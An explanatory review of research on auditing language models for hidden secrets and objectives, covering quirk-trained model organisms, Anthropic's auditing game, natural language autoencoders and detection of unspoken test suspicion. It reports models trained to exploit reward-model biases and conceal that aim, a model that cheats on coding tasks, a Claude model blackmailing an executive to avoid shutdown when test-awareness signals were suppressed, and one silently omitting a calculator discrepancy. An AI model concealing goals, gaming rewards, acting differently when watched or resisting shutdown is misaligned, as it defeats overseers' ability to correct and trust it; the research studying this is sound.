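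They taught each quirk in seven ways. Three methods train a finished model further:

- on example conversations that show the quirk
- on synthetic documents written as if the quirk were normal
- on pairs of answers, with the quirky answer marked as the better one (preference training)

They used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six training setups. The seventh, *integrated* training, is meant to be more realistic. It repeats the preference stage of OLMo's original training, with quirky examples making up less than 2.5 percent of the data. They trained 61 models in total.

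They then made another 96 models by *distillation*, in which a model with the quirk answers a set of prompts and a clean model from the other family trains on the answers.

A strong quirk may be easier to detect than a weak one, regardless of how the model learned it. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until the models given the same quirk all showed it about equally often. The main OLMo models with the submarine quirk mentioned submarines on 75 to 81 percent of military prompts.

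They tested four techniques: activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, and *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's activations to exaggerate whatever training changed. In the main tests, each technique used the difference between the quirky model's activations and those of an earlier version without the quirk. For the oracles, these activations came from prompts unrelated to the quirk. Another language model, which wasn't told what the quirk was, then had to identify it from the oracle's descriptions. The table shows how often it succeeded.

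| Models | Average success with activation oracles (percent) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1 |
| Integrated training only | 10.8 |
| All models distilled from trained models | 16.3 |
| Distilled from models trained on conversations | 28.9 |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Distilled from finished models given preference training | 6.0 |
| Distilled from integrated models | 4.8 |

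The differences were just as large with the logit lens. At OLMo's last layer, submarine-related words received an average of 69 percent of the probability in the model trained only on example conversations and 3 percent in the integrated model, although the two models mentioned submarines about equally often.

No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the technique and the base model. But with oracles and steering, integrated models were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to read. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so the differences between methods probably aren't random variation between training runs.

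Adding unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to read, although earlier work had found that even a small amount did. In eight comparisons with oracles, the quirk became clearly harder to read in two, became clearly easier in two, and stayed about the same in four. Cywiński and colleagues used a much larger share of unrelated chat, which may work better, but these results are a reason not to assume that it made their secrets realistically hard to read.

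Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves a readable trace partly because its data is written in an unnatural style, whereas a distilled model learns from answers in another model's ordinary style. They didn't test this explanation. Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, since models were comparatively easy to read when they were distilled from models that had the quirk only because their prompt described it. Some of these distilled models also showed the quirk where it didn't belong, which may have made them easier to read.

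Sparse features did too poorly to be included in the main comparison. Only one of 12 Gemma models gave a signal above the noise on unrelated prompts, but all five submarine models tested did on military prompts. This looks like the inactive-secret problem again, since the quirk became readable when the prompts were about the subject that triggers it. But an auditor would have to know that subject in advance, and the Italian food quirk stayed mostly unreadable even on prompts about food.

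### Planted secrets and natural ones

Model organisms are useful because researchers know what secret was planted. If a technique finds no secret in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the model has none or the technique failed. With a planted secret, they can count successes and compare the results with those from a model that has no secret. Cywiński and colleagues needed known secrets to calculate any of their scores and to notice that reading works much better on requests for hints than on refusals.

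The objection to these models is that planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. Each model learned its secret in a single round of further training. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that secrets which arise on their own, over many stages of training, may be more spread out inside the model and harder to find, but they didn't test this. The low scores for integrated training also suggest that planted secrets may be easier to read, but they come from very small models with harmless quirks that the models weren't trained to deny. Integrated training is also a way of planting a quirk.

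Auditors may also lack another advantage, access to an earlier version of the model. In the submarine model where the logit lens worked best, related words received 69 percent of the probability when the lens was applied to the difference between the two versions, but only about 0.001 percent when it was applied to the quirky model alone. A developer may well have an earlier version of its own model. But if a secret arose gradually, the difference between the two versions would also include everything else the model learned in the meantime.

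A technique's success on one model organism is therefore weak evidence that it would expose natural concealment. A failure is more informative, because a technique that misses a secret planted by a short round of training will probably do poorly on one that is more spread out. A hidden aim that shaped much of a model's behavior could be an exception, because it would have to be active much more often than a secret word that matters only during the game, giving an auditor more chances to find it.

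The readouts of the secret word worked when the model was giving hints, because it needed the word to give them. An auditor of a real model would probably also learn more by reading its activations while it works on tasks that the secret would affect than while questioning it about the secret. But choosing those tasks requires some idea of what the model is hiding, and in these experiments the auditor already knew what kind of secret to look for.

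## Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a harder test, in which the auditors knew only that something was wrong with the model.

### The auditing game

Developers train chatbots partly by having another model, called a *reward model*, score the chatbots' answers. The reward model learns to imitate human judgments and can make systematic mistakes. A chatbot that had learned about these mistakes could exploit them to get high scores.

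Anthropic made up 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented all 52 biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviors share only one feature, which is that the documents presented them as earning high scores from reward models, so this is good evidence that the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. By default the model's responses readily disclosed this aim, so Anthropic also trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such disclosures.

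Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three of them received a sample of the training data, and the teams' access to the model itself also varied. After the teams had explored freely for a time, Anthropic told each team about one of the 52 behaviors and asked it to find the cause and other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

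The teams got useful hints from talking to the model. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of its answer as private notes, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. But the breakthrough was finding the documents about the biases. A team could then read the full list of biases or ask the model for everything it knew about them.

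The best team found the objective through sparse features, with 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the active features, and found one that responds to documents about reward-model biases. Anthropic initially thought this might be a way to extract knowledge that a model is hiding, but an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the same documents equally well from the same sentence. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so matching them doesn't require access to the model's internals.

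Features were more useful than searching the training data when the starting point was a recipe the model wrote for a chocolate omelette. Searching for text like the recipe only turned up more recipes, but features for reward-model biases were active while the model wrote it. Anthropic switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This linked the behavior to the hidden objective without circuit tracing.

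Even so, most of the teams' success depended on the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues in which automated auditors using a sparse autoencoder could succeed only when its own training text included the documents about the biases. Anthropic points out that real models may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with them.

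### Putting an activation into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a tool that might find such an objective without the training data. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average error

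$$L = \operatorname*{average}_{h}\;\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $V(h)$ is its description and $R(V(h))$ is the rebuilt activation. The share of variance explained is then

$$1 - \frac{L}{\operatorname*{average}_{h}\;\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

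This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. When both models started as copies of the model under study, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the pair on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a point in a text. This step alone brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

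Two models trained together like this could develop a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The tool helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned drinking vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

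### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to check a single statement. All these findings concern claims about the text, which an auditor can check by reading it, but an auditor cares more about claims about the model's thinking, which can't be checked that way.

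Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the training objective. Reconstruction succeeds if the description identifies the activation, and even a false description can do that if the reconstructor has learned which activation it goes with.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports results that fit this argument. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and tracked how useful the descriptions were during training. Every measure improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or what technique the model had used in an unspoken calculation.

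Changes to training can reduce invented claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one, which curbed the growth of invented claims in three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This phase made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when they used the reward throughout training.

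### The same model without its training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the model from the auditing game to automated auditors based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the documents about the biases. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the autoencoder and no access to the model's training data found the hidden objective 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without the autoencoder, they found it less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

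In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. In a separate check, some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study that the training documents had presented as real. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held what the documents taught, and it may have supplied some of this knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activation. The descriptions can still give an auditor a lead, but this possibility makes them weaker evidence of what was active in the model at the time.

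The researchers also knew which layer to read, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model. Output from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When auditors could search only the set of training data that contained the documents, search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

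The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an internal state makes a model more likely to say, also found traces of the objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it at the start of the model's answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt tested, including neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the audited model. However, the researchers counted these two words because they already knew the objective. Someone who didn't would see them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might overlook them.

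The same study examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its training began with documents describing ways to cheat, continued with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and ended with safety training. When a user asked for a function to check credit card numbers, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began its answer. Across 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed such words often in this model and almost never in a comparison model.

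These words are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of them already appeared after the model had trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may partly reflect a subject the model had recently learned about. They also appeared only on coding prompts, which is where the model misbehaved, so an auditor who tested it on other subjects would have found none.

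### Suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Models sometimes voice this suspicion, but they could also keep it unspoken. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any token's description indicated that the model thought it was being tested.

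| Transcripts | Flagged (percent) |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability | 26 |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16 |
| Coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4 |
| Conversations on claude.ai | Under 1 |

The 4 percent comes from two of 50 sessions, both conversations about designing tests. The tool flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests studied. In seven of those ten, the model's output never expressed any suspicion.

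The Jacobian lens paper builds a simpler score from how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" stood out from 100 unrelated words. Twelve of the 16 tests scored higher on average than the coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than ordinary conversations, so this score separates tests from real use less cleanly. The paper presents it only as a proof of concept.

Researchers know the right answer when they plant a secret word in a model, but not when they look for whether a model represents a prompt as a test without saying so. Both groups therefore relied on indirect checks. They compared tests with real use, and they rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests without changing the task. After the rewriting, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several differences were within the noise. The lens score fell on all eleven, clearly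 on eight. The groups also shifted the model's internal state toward or away from representing a test, and both measures moved in the expected direction on all six tests they tried.

These checks are weaker than they may seem. Tests would score higher than real use, and rewritten prompts would score lower, even if the tools only detected the style of a test. One description was counted as suspicion although its wording was only "consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognize a well-known format without considering whether it is being tested. The third check shows that the tools can detect a signal that researchers have added, but that signal came from comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't, so it could represent testing as a topic rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

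Agreement between the two tools slightly strengthens the evidence. The lens score was higher at a position the autoencoder flagged than at an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time. The tools work differently, so they are unlikely to produce the same false result, but the topic of testing could cause errors in both.

The most persuasive evidence links the signals to behavior. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Without intervention, it described the situation as a test in 71 percent of runs and never attempted blackmail. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, it did so in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The signals seem to affect what the model does, whether or not they amount to a belief. But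 the model usually voiced its suspicion in this scenario, so the result is less informative about cases where it doesn't.

In a blackmail test, Opus 4.6 also openly voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the autoencoder flagged, partly because a short passage can fall outside the 50 randomly sampled tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure to compare situations, not to estimate how often a model suspects a test.

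### Comparison with simpler methods

An auditor could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but they prefer their tool because a model might lie, or might notice clues only when asked. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows how much the tool adds to asking.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict which changes alter a model's naturally occurring behavior, and found no benefit. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases, along with changes that had little effect, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the transcript whether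 a given change would alter the behavior. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse features all failed to improve its predictions. The tools didn't help models from two other companies either.

The same tools had helped with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a planted secret appears in the activations as something absent from the conversation, such as "gold" when nobody has mentioned gold. In their view, the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little.

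They also question whether auditors need the tools to come up with explanations. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four puzzling behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated, including the replies in Russian. In at least 60 percent of attempts, the explanation found with the autoencoder was among the model's first three guesses, though an auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

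Bazzani and Mossing offer the best reply. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations therefore contained knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input, so using a stronger model was still simpler. Overseers of the most capable model have no stronger one to use, so the tools could be more valuable to them, although this experiment can't show that they are.

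Karvonen and colleagues also caution that their predictions concerned edits anyone can make and test, whereas auditors most need these tools when no such test is available. They still consider failure on these easier cases a bad sign.

### Whether an audit needs circuits

All the tools in these audits read internal states. Researchers who found the hidden objective did not need to trace how one component affects the next, so circuit analysis may be unnecessary for finding such objectives. Changing a state can sometimes show that it matters, as with the chocolate omelette.

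Explaining why a model did something is harder with these tools. In the prediction experiment, their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behavior. But the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding these causal relationships may require access to weights or circuits, though better tools for reading activations might be enough.

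Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give one example in which tracing helped. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the descriptions at that point referred to deception. Earlier descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the model's own answer had outweighed the calculator's. The graph made a plan to deceive look less likely, but the task was a short calculation that required no stored facts about the world.
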